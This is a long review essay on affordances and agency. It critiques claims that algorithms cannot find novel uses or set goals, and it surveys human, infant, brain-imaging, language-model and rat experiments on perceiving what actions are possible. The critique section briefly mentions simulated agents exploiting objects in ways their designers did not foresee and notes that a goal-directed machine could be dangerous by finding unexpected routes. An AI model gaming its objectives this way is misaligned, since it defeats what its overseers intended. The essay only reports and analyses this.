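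This argument has some merit, since a network that sees only ordinary photographs won't discover that an object is warm. But human eyes also have a fixed set of receptors, and people can't see warmth either. Roli and colleagues would need to explain why a fixed kind of input prevents a network, but not a person, from finding anything new.

One of their own examples weakens their argument. They describe a puzzle that looks like algebra but is solved by counting the closed loops in the shapes of the digits, so that an 8 counts as two and a 0 as one. They use it to show that people can switch between ways of looking at a problem. They are right that a program that stored the digits only as quantities could never find the solution, but a program that received a picture of the puzzle would have the loops in its input. The example therefore shows that a poor choice of input can make a problem insoluble,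 which is a weaker conclusion than the one they want.

Roli and colleagues also consider the objection that programs often surprise their programmers. They answer that surprise only shows the limits of the person watching. A chess program's move may astonish its opponent and still follow from the rules and a very long calculation. This is a good reply, but if a move can't be new because it follows from the program and its inputs, then a person's idea can't be new if it follows from her brain state and what she has seen. They must therefore deny that people's ideas follow from such things in any way a computer could reproduce.

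The paper's closest thing to experimental evidence comes from artificial life, the attempt to produce lifelike evolution inside a computer. In one such system, Avida, digital "organisms" process simulated nutrients, reproduce and evolve, and some become predators or parasites. Roli and colleagues say that all such simulations eventually get stuck at some level of complexity and never produce anything beyond what their designers implicitly put in. Their theory predicts this, but so does the simpler explanation that the simulated worlds were small and offered little to discover. The word "implicitly" also makes the claim hard to test, because one can always say that the rules allowed whatever new trick a digital organism evolves.

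### Small worlds and large worlds

Jaeger and colleagues make a better version of the argument, based on the need to pick out what is relevant. They use the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between "small" and "large" worlds. Chess is a small world because the pieces, the legal moves and what counts as winning are all settled before the game starts. Living things are in a large world, where clues are scarce and often misleading, and where it may be unclear what the problem is. Someone has to define a problem precisely before anyone can solve it by calculation, and Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm can define the problem for itself.

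The argument relies mainly on a regress. A program can search for a solution only within a limited set of possibilities. Choosing that set is a problem too, so it requires another search, which needs its own limited set, and so on. Rules of thumb don't stop the regress. A rule such as "use something heavy" helps only in some situations, and the program would first have to work out whether it was in one of them.

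But organisms would face the same regress if they had to work everything out from nothing. On Jaeger and colleagues' own account, bacteria inherit their responses to chemicals, and this inherited starting point stops the regress. A program could also have a starting point, from its designers or from training, and improve on it by trial and error. Jaeger and colleagues reply that a program's starting point only reflects what somebody else finds relevant. That may be so, but this is an objection about goals, and a program could still discover many new uses while working on other people's problems.

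The remaining part of the argument about novelty is a prediction that algorithms will do badly in unfamiliar situations where nobody has defined the problem for them. This is reasonable to test, and the result could depend a lot on the machine. Simulated agents have already exploited objects in ways their designers hadn't foreseen.

### If physics is computable

Organisms consist of atoms, which gives a more general reason to doubt that they can do something no algorithm can. If a computer could calculate what atoms do, it could in principle simulate a person with a coconut and an engine block, and sooner or later the simulated person would use the block to crack the coconut. The program would represent only particles and forces, not coconuts or tools. Simulating the 10²⁸ or so atoms in a human body is hopelessly impractical, but that doesn't answer the objection, because Roli and colleagues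 claim that such a program is impossible in principle.

Jaeger and colleagues reject the *physical Church-Turing conjecture*, which holds that a Turing machine (Alan Turing's idealised computer, with unlimited memory) could compute every physical process. They note that physical processes don't obviously happen in discrete steps, and that few are deterministic in the way algorithms are. They also point out that Turing was describing how a human clerk calculates by rote, so it is a mistake to assume that the world itself is a computer.

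This last point is correct, but the objection requires only that a computer can approximate a person closely enough for the simulated person to behave like a real one. Weather forecasters simulate storms without thinking that a storm is a calculation. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, calls it trivially true that computers can approximate physical processes. He also writes that, at first sight, nothing prevents a simulation from fully capturing the dynamics of living systems, and he mentions programs that copy themselves or rewrite their own rules. He then gives two reasons to think something would still be missing.

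One of them is a result by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who tried to describe the organisation of a living cell using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies mappings. In its simplest form, his model has three:

$f: A \to B$

$\Phi: B \to H(A,B)$

$\beta: H(A,B) \to H(B, H(A,B))$

Here *f* is metabolism, which turns raw materials *A* into products *B*. Since the machinery of metabolism wears out, the cell needs a repair process, Φ, which uses the products to make *f* again. *H(A,B)* is the set of mappings from *A* to *B*. Repair wears out as well, so β makes Φ again. β would need a replacement too, and so on without end, but Rosen showed that under certain conditions something in *B* can serve as β. The system then produces all of its own mappings, which is a mathematical version of organizational closure.

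Rosen argued that a system of this kind "has no largest model". As Roli and colleagues explain it, any formal model of an organism will leave out some of its behaviour, and a model extended to include that behaviour will leave out something else. They compare this to Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove.

It isn't clear how far the result can be relied on. Roli and colleagues describe it as a proof, while Jaeger and colleagues call it a conjecture, although they think Rosen argued for it rigorously. In 2006 Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho concluded that the argument was wrong, partly because Rosen had left some central notions ill-defined. Rosen's former student A. H. Louie published a defence the following year. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart wrote a computable version of Rosen's diagram.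 Roli and colleagues accept this, but reply that Rosen never said computers couldn't model *some* of what an organism does.

But that reply concedes most of what the argument about novelty needs. Even if every model of a person leaves something out, the missing part may not be her ability to see that an engine block would open a coconut. Roli and colleagues say that mathematicians carried on using number theory after Gödel because the statements that don't fit rarely come up in practice. Someone trying to build a robot that improvises would be content with a similar level of incompleteness.

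Jaeger's other reason is that computers keep software and hardware apart and cells don't. In a cell, genes specify enzymes, and the enzymes, once folded in the right chemical surroundings, read and copy the genes. The "software" builds the "hardware" that runs it, which a computer program doesn't do. A program also spends no energy to stay in existence, and its owner can erase it and reload it years later with no loss. Jaeger thinks an algorithm would have to generate its own hardware according to its own goals to be embodied as a cell is, and he doubts that anyone will manage this soon, if at all.

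A simulation does differ from the real thing, but how much that matters depends on what the simulation is for. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, but a simulated accountant can add up real bills, because a correct sum is correct whatever produced it. Finding a new use for an object is more like adding up bills. If the simulated person worked out how to open a coconut, someone could read the method off the screen and try it. But she wouldn't have to eat to keep existing, even if her simulated stomach were empty. So Jaeger's point gives some support to the argument about goals but hardly any to the one about novelty.

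### Whose goal counts?

The argument about goals fails if "goal" changes meaning between its premises. To notice that the engine block will open a coconut, a robot needs an outcome to aim at, such as an open coconut, and Roli and colleagues give it one in their example. When they then say that goals require needs, they mean goals that matter to whoever has them. The robot's goal doesn't matter to the robot, but it is still enough to make sharp corners relevant. So one can accept that only living things have goals that matter to them and still think that a machine could find affordances.

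Gibson's definition also implies that an engine block affords cracking a coconut whether or not anyone wants to crack one. Roli and colleagues instead define affordances by their relevance to an agent's goals, which brings needs into the argument from the start.

Their argument is stronger when they claim only that machines don't set their own goals. In their reply about deep learning, they point out that learning programs are built to raise or lower a score that designers choose. Someone still has to choose the score even when it rewards exploration in general rather than a particular task.

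Natural selection gave animals hunger and pain, much as an engineer gives a robot its reward function, so animals didn't choose these signals either. However, an animal that ignored its hunger would die, whereas a low score usually does a program no harm. Jaeger and colleagues could therefore grant that both kinds of signal come from elsewhere, and argue that the important difference is whether the system itself has anything at stake.

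If this is the reason, it has little to do with algorithms. A robot that built and repaired its own parts would have something at stake even if it had an ordinary computer for a brain. Roli and colleagues come close to accepting this when they consider the objection that computing may change. They limit their claim to the present approach to AI, which they identify with Turing machines, and mention robots made from living cells as one way around it. They add that a machine which chose its own goals would by definition not share ours, but people choose their own goals and often choose the same ones as their neighbours.

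The most serious objection Roli and colleagues discuss is that nobody may be able to tell a good imitation of agency from the real thing. Their example is a dot of red light on the wall of the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco. A simple feedback mechanism moves the dot away at the last moment whenever visitors try to touch it, and people naturally think it is trying to escape. They reply that their account of organisms isn't based only on behaviour that looks purposeful. It also explains how organisms maintain and repair themselves, which the dot doesn't do. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested these basic abilities in the laboratory, but expect that someone will.

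That is a fair defence of the argument about goals, since two systems could behave alike while only one of them maintained itself. It doesn't work for the argument about novelty, which is that algorithms are unable to do certain things. A machine that imitated human improvisation perfectly would open the coconut, and that argument would be wrong.

Roli and colleagues conclude that fears of AGI as a threat to humanity are greatly exaggerated, because a machine that wants nothing will not want to replace us. They do say that AI can be harmful in other ways and needs regulation. But a system that steers towards an outcome can be dangerous whether or not the outcome matters to it. To be reassured, we would also need machines to be bad at finding unexpected ways to reach that outcome. This depends on the paper's argument about novelty, which is weaker than its argument about goals.

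### Two more cautious positions

Other researchers agree that living things learn and acquire goals very differently from today's AI systems, but don't conclude that machines could never do the same. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on the order in which learning happens. Engineers who want a robot to follow instructions often start with a language model trained on a huge collection of text, then add images and movements. The robot has selected almost none of this material itself. It may act and learn for itself later, usually for a much shorter time. Children learn in the opposite order. A child handles cups, and perhaps drops a few, before she learns the word "fragile", so the word refers to something she has already experienced.

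Pezzulo and colleagues describe a brain network that estimates the state of the body, predicts what it will need and helps meet those needs, whether by sweating or by buying an umbrella. The network also marks outcomes as good or bad for the animal. They write that organisms therefore have needs and goals "from the outset", whereas designers typically impose goals on AI systems later.

They also think that brains start with useful activity of their own, which experience then adjusts. One of their examples is *C. elegans*, a tiny nematode worm with fewer than 400 nerve cells. Recordings from 109 of these cells in a worm that couldn't move showed patterns corresponding to crawling forwards, reversing and turning, so the patterns don't depend on the worm moving at the time. But the worm had presumably crawled before, so the patterns may have come from experience. Better evidence that useful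 activity comes first is that some of the brain activity mammals use to find their way is present before they have had any practice at it.

All this evidence is about animals, so it can show how evolution solved a problem but not that there is no other solution. Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown which features of biological learning are essential and which are accidents of evolution. Passive training may run into a fundamental limit, or it may lead to much the same knowledge of, say, space as moving around does. They suggest that language models dominate partly because text is plentiful and takes little computation to process, which is a fact about computers that tells us little about intelligence. They think the biological route is worth trying, especially for robots that have to interact well with people, but admit that engineers can't yet learn from neuroscience exactly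 what to build.

Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, go further towards the enactivists. This is notable because Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. They want AI research to take up four enactive ideas: experience, the inseparability of action and perception, autonomy, and embodiment. They object to passive learning for much the same reason as Pezzulo and colleagues. A system that has watched many videos of traffic lights may predict correctly that yellow comes after green, but it has learned nothing about what to do if the light breaks. An agent that had learned by acting could investigate or try to fix it. Rafiee and Sutton regard the difference between passive and active learning as one of kind, while Pezzulo and colleagues leave open how much it matters.

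On autonomy, Rafiee and Sutton separate two questions that Roli and colleagues tend to treat as one: whether a system evaluates its own behaviour, and where its standard of success comes from. In supervised learning, where a program learns from examples that people have labelled, both the evaluation and the standard come from outside the program. A thermostat-like controller constantly measures how far it is from a target, but a person sets the target. A reinforcement learner can also evaluate a whole course of action by its consequences, including long-delayed ones, but its reward function still comes from the designers.

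They class large language models as supervised learning, on the grounds that these models learn by imitating human text and can't evaluate their own output without an outside signal. This is too simple for recent models, which developers also train by reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where another program can check the answer. But that only moves them into the reinforcement learning category, where the standard of success still comes from outside. Rafiee and Sutton say the same about programs that reward themselves for learning something new, because their standards, though less rigid, don't arise from any need of the program to keep itself going.

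Unlike Roli and colleagues, they treat this as a problem for AI researchers to work on, but they admit that they haven't turned their proposal into something engineers could build or test. They ask, for example, what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, and suggest maintaining battery charge, intact hardware or learned skills. The choice matters a great deal because engineers can easily build a robot that returns to its charger when its battery runs low. If that is enough, machines with needs already exist. Jaeger would say it isn't nearly enough, because the robot didn't make the battery.

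## Experiments on how people see what they can do

A step that is easy for one hiker may be impossible for another, and most people can tell whether they can climb it before they try. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have measured how well people make these judgements. Their basic method is to express an object's size in units of the body, for example by dividing the height of a step by the length of the climber's leg. On Gibson's definition, the highest step people think they can climb should vary with their size, but its ratio to their leg length should be the same.

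### Stairs and doorways

In 1984, William Warren published the first experiments specifically about affordances. He showed steps of different heights to a group of short people and a group of tall people, and asked whether they could climb them. *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* describes how he looked for the "critical" step, the height that people called climbable half the time. It was higher for the tall group, but when Warren divided it by leg length, the difference disappeared. For both groups, the critical height was 0.88 times leg length.

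Warren also worked out where the line ought to be. To climb a very high step, a person stands on one straight leg and puts the other foot on the step with the knee fully bent. Let *L* be the length of the whole leg, *U* the upper leg and *K* the lower leg including the foot. The highest possible step is then

$R_c = L + U - K$

The straight leg holds the hip at height *L* above the ground. The other lower leg rises *K* from the step to the knee, and the folded thigh drops *U* from the knee to the hip, so the hip is *K* − *U* above the step. Subtracting this from *L* gives the formula. If the thigh makes up 44% of the leg and the rest 56%, the result is 0.88 of the leg's length. Warren thought the ratio was constant because tall and short adults have legs of similar proportions.

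The most comfortable step is lower than the highest one a person can climb. Warren measured the energy people used on stairs with different risers (the vertical part of each step), and found that they used the least when the riser was about a quarter of their leg length. People who only looked at the stairs preferred about the same height. The stairs they compared may all have been climbable, and a preference among things one can do is closer to an invitation than to an affordance. Here, that preference matched the energy needed to climb. But nobody in the experiment was trying to get anywhere, so it doesn't show how people weigh that effort against a reason to climb.

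People judge doorways in a similar way. In 1987 Warren and Suzanne Whang had broad and narrow people walk through openings of different widths, and noted when they turned their shoulders. Snapp-Childs and Bingham (2009) report in *The affordance of barrier crossing in young children* that the walkers started to turn when the opening was less than 1.3 times as wide as their shoulders. In principle an opening as wide as the shoulders is enough, but people sway as they walk, and the extra 30% keeps them from hitting the frame.

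Suppose one hiker has legs 80 cm long and shoulders 40 cm wide, and her companion has 95 cm legs and 50 cm shoulders. They reach a rock step 75 cm high. Her limit for stepping up without hands is 0.88 × 80, or about 70 cm, so she needs her hands or another way round. His limit is about 84 cm, so he can step up. Further on, the path runs between two boulders 58 cm apart. She walks straight through because the gap is 1.45 times her shoulder width, but he turns sideways because it is only 1.16 times his. She would find stair risers of about 20 cm most comfortable, and he would prefer about 24 cm.

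People who stood still and only judged whether they could walk through an opening accepted ones 15–20% wider than their shoulders, a smaller margin than they left when walking. Perhaps people standing still easily forget that they sway when they walk. What people say they can do is only a rough guide to what they do, which matters because many later experiments asked only for judgements.

Warren and Whang proposed that people judge a doorway's width relative to their shoulders by using the height of their own eyes above the ground as a ruler. On level ground, the horizon crosses everything at the observer's eye level, so people can see how big things are relative to that height without knowing any length in centimetres. When Warren and Whang altered participants' apparent eye height, the openings participants judged passable changed in the predicted direction. So people seem to use the kind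 of information Gibson said was in the light. It doesn't follow that they use it without inference, since a brain that calculated widths from eye height would make the same errors.

### What leg length leaves out

Leg length predicts how high a step healthy young adults can climb, but it is a poor guide for some other people. Children aged six to ten chose a highest step of 0.88 of their leg length, just like Warren's adults, but older adults both chose and managed lower steps for their leg length. They had less strength and stiffer hips, so their judgements were probably accurate for their bodies. A ratio like 0.88 therefore usefully summarises what a certain group can do, but the affordance also depends on strength, flexibility and skill.

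Snapp-Childs and Bingham studied skill by measuring real steps. They had 11 four-year-olds, 11 six-year-olds and 10 adults walk along a raised walkway and step over a gap, over a piece of foam, or up onto a higher section. They made each barrier 20–25% of the participant's leg length, so none was hard to cross. Cameras tracked how far the leading toe passed above the edge. The four-year-olds lifted their feet higher relative to leg length than the adults did, and their clearance varied more from step to step. If leg proportions were all that mattered, everyone should have left the same clearance relative to leg length.

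Measured in leg lengths, the average clearance *C* went up with its own variability *V* (the standard deviation over repeated steps) roughly as

$C = 2.14V + 0.09$

By this formula, a child with 50 cm legs whose clearance varies by 2 cm would lift her toes about 9 cm over the barrier. A child of the same size whose clearance varies by 1 cm would lift hers between 6 and 7 cm. So the less steady walker leaves more room for error.

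Snapp-Childs and Bingham considered whether the children instead stepped high for some other reason and were then careless because they had room to spare. They argue against this because the children's steps also varied more in length and width on the approach to the barrier, where there was nothing to clear. The argument is reasonable, but variability accounted for only 15% of the differences in clearance for the foam, compared with 68% for the gap.

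A more direct test of whether people take account of their own bodies is to change their bodies. Comalli, Franchak and colleagues (2013) list several experiments in which researchers put college-age adults in platform shoes, tall helmets, padded gloves or packs that imitate pregnancy. The volunteers adjusted to what they could now do. People wearing a helmet, for example, began to duck at about the same ratio of barrier height to total height, including the helmet, as they did without it. This is better evidence for body-scaling than a comparison of tall and short people, because the same person has the same general knowledge of doorways with and without a helmet.

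The ratios are hard to compare because, as Franchak and Adolph (2014) point out, researchers define the critical point in different ways. It may be the smallest doorway someone can get through, the highest barrier that still makes them duck, or the step height that people call climbable half the time, and these need not match. The 0.88 for stairs marks a limit on what the leg can do, whereas the 1.3 for doorways marks where people change how they walk, well before they would get stuck. The two ratios therefore don't show that people are more cautious about doorways than about stairs.

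### Infants on slopes

In the 1990s, Karen Adolph studied infants, who had had only a few weeks to learn what their bodies could do, compared with decades for adults. She tested them repeatedly on an adjustable slope, from about the time they began to crawl until after they could walk. A parent at the far end encouraged the infant to come, and an experimenter stayed alongside to catch any infant who fell. Adolph found the steepest slope each infant could manage at that age, so she could compare their attempts with their current limit instead of with a fixed angle.

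New crawlers went headfirst down slopes far too steep for them. Over weeks of crawling, they became much better at telling safe slopes from risky ones, and on risky slopes they stayed at the top or found another way down, such as sliding. When they began to walk, they went over the edge of slopes they would have refused as crawlers a few weeks earlier. They had to learn their limits again, which took about as long as the first time. Infants whom Adolph tested only a few times did much the same, so the improvement must have come mostly from everyday crawling and walking, not practice on her slope.

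What the infants learned was specific to a way of moving. If they had simply learned that steep slopes are dangerous, they would have avoided them as walkers too. This makes sense, because an infant who has just stood up has new limits to discover. This finding also complicates Gibson's claim that light carries enough information to perceive affordances. Even if it does, infants need weeks of moving about before they can use that information, and more weeks when they change how they move. Snapp-Childs and Bingham note a similar pattern in research on barriers and gaps, where infants' experience of moving was a better predictor of what they could do than their body measurements were.

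### A break near the size of a person

The studies so far took one action at a time. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Body size as a metric for the affordable world*, asked instead whether body size divides up the whole range of everyday objects. They showed 528 people in China, mostly students at Tsinghua University, pictures of objects and asked questions such as "Which objects are sit-able?" for 14 actions. The analysis covered 24 objects, from things the size of an apple up to an aeroplane. (The participants also saw three animals, which Feng and colleagues left out.)

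Each object had a list of 14 percentages. For example, 88% of people said that a hammer could be grasped. Feng and colleagues counted two objects as similar in their affordances if their lists rose and fell together. They sorted the objects into seven size ranks and compared each rank with the next. Most neighbouring ranks were fairly similar, with correlations above 0.45. But the similarity fell to about zero between the fourth rank, whose objects average 77 cm across the diagonal, and the fifth, whose objects average 146 cm. The objects' sizes showed no matching jump. People mostly chose hand actions, such as grasping and throwing, for objects below the break and whole-body actions, such as sitting and standing, for objects above it.

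The location of the break is uncertain. When Feng and colleagues compared individual objects on either side of it, the pairs had an average size of 104 cm, but they give a 95% confidence interval of 105–130 cm, so one of these figures must be wrong. The drop was also much clearer when they compared it with the ranks below (p < 0.001) than with the ranks above (p = 0.048). With only 24 objects, the result depends heavily on which ones happened to be in the two middle ranks.

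A break near human size could also be a coincidence. Manufacturers make many small things to fit the hand and many larger ones to sit or lie on, so people might answer based on what objects are for rather than by comparing them with their bodies. To test this, Feng and colleagues asked new participants to answer while imagining that they were as small as a cat or as large as an elephant. They excluded people who later reported imagining a height between 100 and 200 cm, which left 100 participants across both groups. The average imagined height was 42 cm in the cat group and 450 cm in the elephant group, though heights in the elephant group varied greatly.

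For the imaginary cats, the break moved down one rank, and the drop was statistically significant on both sides (p = 0.039 and 0.047). For the imaginary elephants, similarity fell among the largest objects instead, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.099 and 0.069). The tests were one-sided, which is defensible because Feng and colleagues expected a drop. Two-sided tests would double the p-values, putting both cat results above the usual threshold of 0.05. The shift is promising, but someone should repeat the experiment with more objects.

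Imagining a different body changed people's answers, and Feng and colleagues take this as evidence against Gibson's view that people perceive affordances directly. It isn't strong evidence, because someone who wonders what a cat-sized person could lift is reasoning about a picture, and Gibson could accept that people reason. The volunteers in helmets and platform shoes, by contrast, faced real barriers with bodies that had actually changed.

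Feng and colleagues then put the same questions to language models, using the objects' names instead of pictures. They ran ChatGPT 20 times with GPT-3.5 and 20 times with GPT-4. Both versions showed a drop between the fourth and fifth ranks, as the human participants had, but it was smaller than in people and significant only against the ranks below. Two older models, BERT and GPT-2, showed no reliable break. This might be because they were less capable, as Feng and colleagues suggest, but they also did a different task. ChatGPT could answer in words, whereas the researchers had to score BERT and GPT-2 on the probability they gave each object's name as the missing word in a sentence.

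ChatGPT presumably got the pattern from text in which people sit on beds and throw balls. So text alone can convey part of what people know about affordances, at least for familiar objects and typical bodies. Seeing whether a particular step is too high for a particular person's legs takes much more than that, and researchers have since given newer models harder tests. But the result also makes the human answers weaker evidence that people consult their own bodies, because if a system without a body produces the break, people could produce it from general knowledge too. The cat experiment is the best reply to this objection, but it would be more convincing if ChatGPT failed the same test.

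Feng and colleagues scanned the brains of 12 students as they judged whether they could grasp, kick, sit on or lift four things: a bottle, a football, a bed and a piano. The scanner measured changes in blood flow, a rough sign of nerve cell activity. In two regions that respond to objects, one linked to recognising them and the other to using tools, activity differed depending on whether the action suited the object, but only for the bottle and the football. The researchers suggest that people treat things larger than their bodies as part of the background, and that only objects they can manipulate offer affordances.

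That conclusion goes too far. Their own participants said that large objects afford sitting and standing. A bed affords lying down even if nobody can pick it up. It is more accurate to say that small and large objects afford different kinds of action. The scan is also weak evidence for the stronger claim, since it involved 12 people and two large objects and included no question about playing the piano.

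### Places to walk, swim and climb

*Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior* (2025), by Clemens Bartnik and colleagues, suggests that the brain registers what people can do in a landscape, which it would have little reason to do if large things were only background. They showed people photographs of real indoor and outdoor places and asked which of six ways of moving, such as walking, swimming or climbing, each place allowed. The answers sorted the places into distinct groups, but Bartnik and colleagues needed at least three dimensions to account for them, rather than a single scale such as from easy to hard going.

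They then used representational similarity analysis to compare these answers with brain scans. This method produces a table of how similar the patterns of brain activity are for every pair of pictures. Researchers compare that table with another, such as a table of how similarly people rated each pair for walking and swimming. A good match suggests that the brain region distinguishes the pictures in a similar way to the ratings.

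The tables matched in parts of visual cortex that respond strongly to scenes. Places that allow the same movement may also look alike, as two lakes do, so Bartnik and colleagues checked whether the match could be due to the objects in the picture, the surface materials, the type of scene or its overall visual properties. They found a separate pattern for ways of moving, which appeared whatever task people did in the scanner. This fits Gibson's idea that an affordance stays the same when the observer's needs change, since the brain seems to register that a lake is swimmable even when the person hasn't been asked about swimming.

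The participants were lying still, though, so the experiment can't show whether they would have used this pattern to decide where to go. Scans of blood flow also can't show whether the brain works out the possible movements before or after it recognises the scene, because blood flow changes over seconds. Electrical recordings are much faster, and researchers have used them in monkeys to watch possible actions compete before the animal chooses.

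Bartnik and colleagues also compared people's judgements and brain activity with artificial neural networks. Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes, or to do other visual tasks, matched the human data less well for ways of moving than for objects. Training networks directly on which movements each place allows brought them closer to human judgements, as did using language descriptions centred on affordances, but none of them fully captured what people perceive.

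The networks improved when researchers changed the training labels, even though they still had no bodies, so part of the gap came from what they had learned to look for. The rest might be due to the lack of a body, since the networks have never walked or swum, to too little training, or to their design. This comparison can't separate these explanations.

### Affordances of a number

The entorhinal cortex, on the inner side of the temporal lobe, helps animals and people keep track of where they are. In *Action information is integrated into entorhinal representations of conceptual space*, Eperon, Doeller and colleagues (2026) asked whether it also represents affordances, meaning what someone can do from a given position, even when that position is an idea rather than a physical place.

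Participants imagined they were archaeologists who had found a strange number system in some caves, in which each number could turn into only two others. For one participant, 22 could become 23 or 24, so it "afforded" adding 1 or 2. The number 23 afforded subtracting 1 or 2, while 21 and 24 both afforded adding or subtracting 2. The same pattern repeated along the number line, so anyone who had learned it could work out the options for a number they had never seen. Of 60 volunteers, 57 learned the system well enough to be included, and they answered about 83% of the test questions correctly in the scanner.

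If the entorhinal cortex represents the available actions, its activity should be most alike for 21 and 24, which share both actions, and least alike for 22 and 23, which share neither. Representational similarity analysis found this pattern on the right side of the brain (p = 0.019) but not on the left. The eye-tracking evidence was clearer. In the 46 people with usable data, gaze drifted further right for numbers that only allowed adding than for numbers that only allowed subtracting, as if people were looking along a number line. Eperon and colleagues checked that the eye movements didn't explain the entorhinal pattern. But a search of the whole brain found no region that passed the usual statistical correction, so the brain result needs repeating before anyone relies heavily on it.

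It is also debatable whether these are affordances. Eperon and colleagues explicitly use the word for any set of actions connected with a state, whether or not they involve movement. The rule that turns 22 into 24 doesn't depend on a person's legs or hands, so someone with a completely different body could learn it. Gibson's postbox also depends on rules that people made up, but a person still has to walk up to it and reach the slot.

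## Animal experiments on need, cues and choice

Someone who can see that she is able to climb a step still needs a reason to climb it. To study such reasons, an experimenter has to change what an animal needs while keeping everything else the same. This is hard to do with people, but an injection can leave a rat short of salt overnight, and a light can switch on the thirst neurons of a mouse that has just drunk enough. Lewin had proposed that a starving man dashes for a loaf of bread because of both his hunger and the loaf in front of him. Experiments on rats and mice support him, but they also show that a need can make an animal approach something at once without changing what it will work for.

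### A test for goals

A rat that presses a lever for food may be trying to get the food, or it may press simply because pressing was rewarded before. The behavior looks the same either way, so Tolman and Gibson could keep disagreeing about rats in mazes. In the 1980s the Cambridge psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues developed a test to distinguish the two explanations. They changed how much a rat valued the food, then let it press the lever again with the food supply switched off. A rat that immediately presses less must know both what the lever produces and what that is now worth. If the lever still delivered food, the rat could discover the change by eating it and learn to press less through ordinary trial and error.

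Experimenters can change the value of food by changing what the rat needs. The review *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain. One action earned food pellets and the other a sugar solution. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry. Although the sugar solution is mostly water, the rats worked harder at the action that used to produce it only if they had already had a chance to drink it while thirsty.

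Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, called this *incentive learning*. They argued that a bodily state changes the value an animal puts on the result of an action only after the animal has experienced that result in that state. The same applies when a need goes away. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, taught hungry rats to press a lever for pellets and then tested them when they were no longer hungry. The rats pressed as much as before unless they had eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry. Likewise, rats that had fallen ill after drinking a sugar solution kept working for it until they tasted it again and found that they now disliked it.

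The rule has limits. After a lot of training, the rats that Dickinson and colleagues studied kept pressing even if they had eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry, as if pressing had become a habit. Another experiment appears to be an exception to the rule. Thirsty rats learned one action that earned sugar solution and another that earned salt water. When the experimenters made them hungry instead, the rats favoured the sugar action without tasting the solutions again. This may be because thirsty rats eat less dry food, so these rats had already tasted the sugar while somewhat hungry.

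The test also works in mice. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* (2018) tested groups of 5 to 11 animals for five minutes without rewards, and linked the learning to a region of cortex just above the eyes.

If people worked the same way, a hiker who had only eaten the hut's soup when she was full wouldn't walk any faster to get it when she was starving.

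### The salt lever

An experiment with salt seemed to show the opposite. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, gave 12 rats a solution of 9% salt, about three times as salty as seawater. Rats usually refuse to drink anything that salty, so a tube delivered it into their mouths. Just before each dose, a metal lever came out of the wall with its own sound. A different lever, on the opposite wall, came out before a dose of sugar solution, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats didn't have to press any of them. They soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes staying against the far wall.

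After at least 50 of these pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with drugs that mimic a lack of sodium, which the rats had never experienced. The next day the levers came out again, but no solution followed. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it within seconds, and they pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, even though they had only ever found the salt solution disgusting. They were no keener on the sugar lever than before and still ignored the third, so the drugs hadn't just made them restless or fond of levers.

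Later that day the solution flowed again, and the rats licked their paws and stuck out their tongues, as rats do when they taste something sweet. These reactions were 40 times as common as on any previous day. The lever's attraction depended on the rats' need for sodium. Several days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the lever attracted them much less, even though they hadn't tasted the 9% solution since.

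Twelve rats is a small group, but the change was large and essentially all of them showed it. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that the sugar lever may have helped by teaching the rats that a lever can be attractive, but that wouldn't explain why the rats chose the salt lever over the third one. The effect also appears without levers. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes earlier experiments in which rats short of salt drank a bitter or sour liquid that had previously been mixed with salt, before they had ever tasted salt while short of it.

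Robinson and Berridge use a formula from that model to describe the change. If we leave out a term for rewards further in the future, it is

$\tilde{V} = r + \log \kappa$

Here *r* is the value the animal has learned for the cue, κ depends on its present bodily state, and Ṽ is the cue's pull. In the state the rat was trained in, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the pull equals the learned value. If the learned value is −2 and κ rises to 100, the natural logarithm of κ is about 4.6 and the pull becomes +2.6.

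The formula describes the change but doesn't really explain it. κ has to rise for the salt lever and stay at 1 for the sugar lever, but the formula doesn't determine which cues a lack of salt should affect. For κ to rise only for the salt lever, the rats must have remembered that this lever came before something *salty*, not just something unpleasant. Robinson and Berridge draw this conclusion, which is probably the most important thing the experiment tells us about memory.

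The researchers also examined the brains of 21 other rats for Fos, a protein that many nerve cells make after a burst of activity. In part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, seeing the lever while short of salt raised Fos to about 1,700% above normal. Being short of salt without seeing the lever had a smaller effect. Each group had only a few rats, and Fos shows which cells were active, not whether they caused the approach.

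### Why the two results don't conflict

The LessWrong forum post *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes the puzzle. The salt rats acted as if they knew salty water would be good in a state they had never been in, but the sugar rats acted as if they didn't know a drink would be good when they were thirsty.

Robinson and Berridge cite earlier work in which rats short of salt did not pursue actions that would have got them some until they had tasted salt in that state. The need and the substance were the same as in Robinson and Berridge's own experiment, so the difference in results more likely comes from what each experiment measured than from something special about salt or an inborn knowledge of what to do when short of it.

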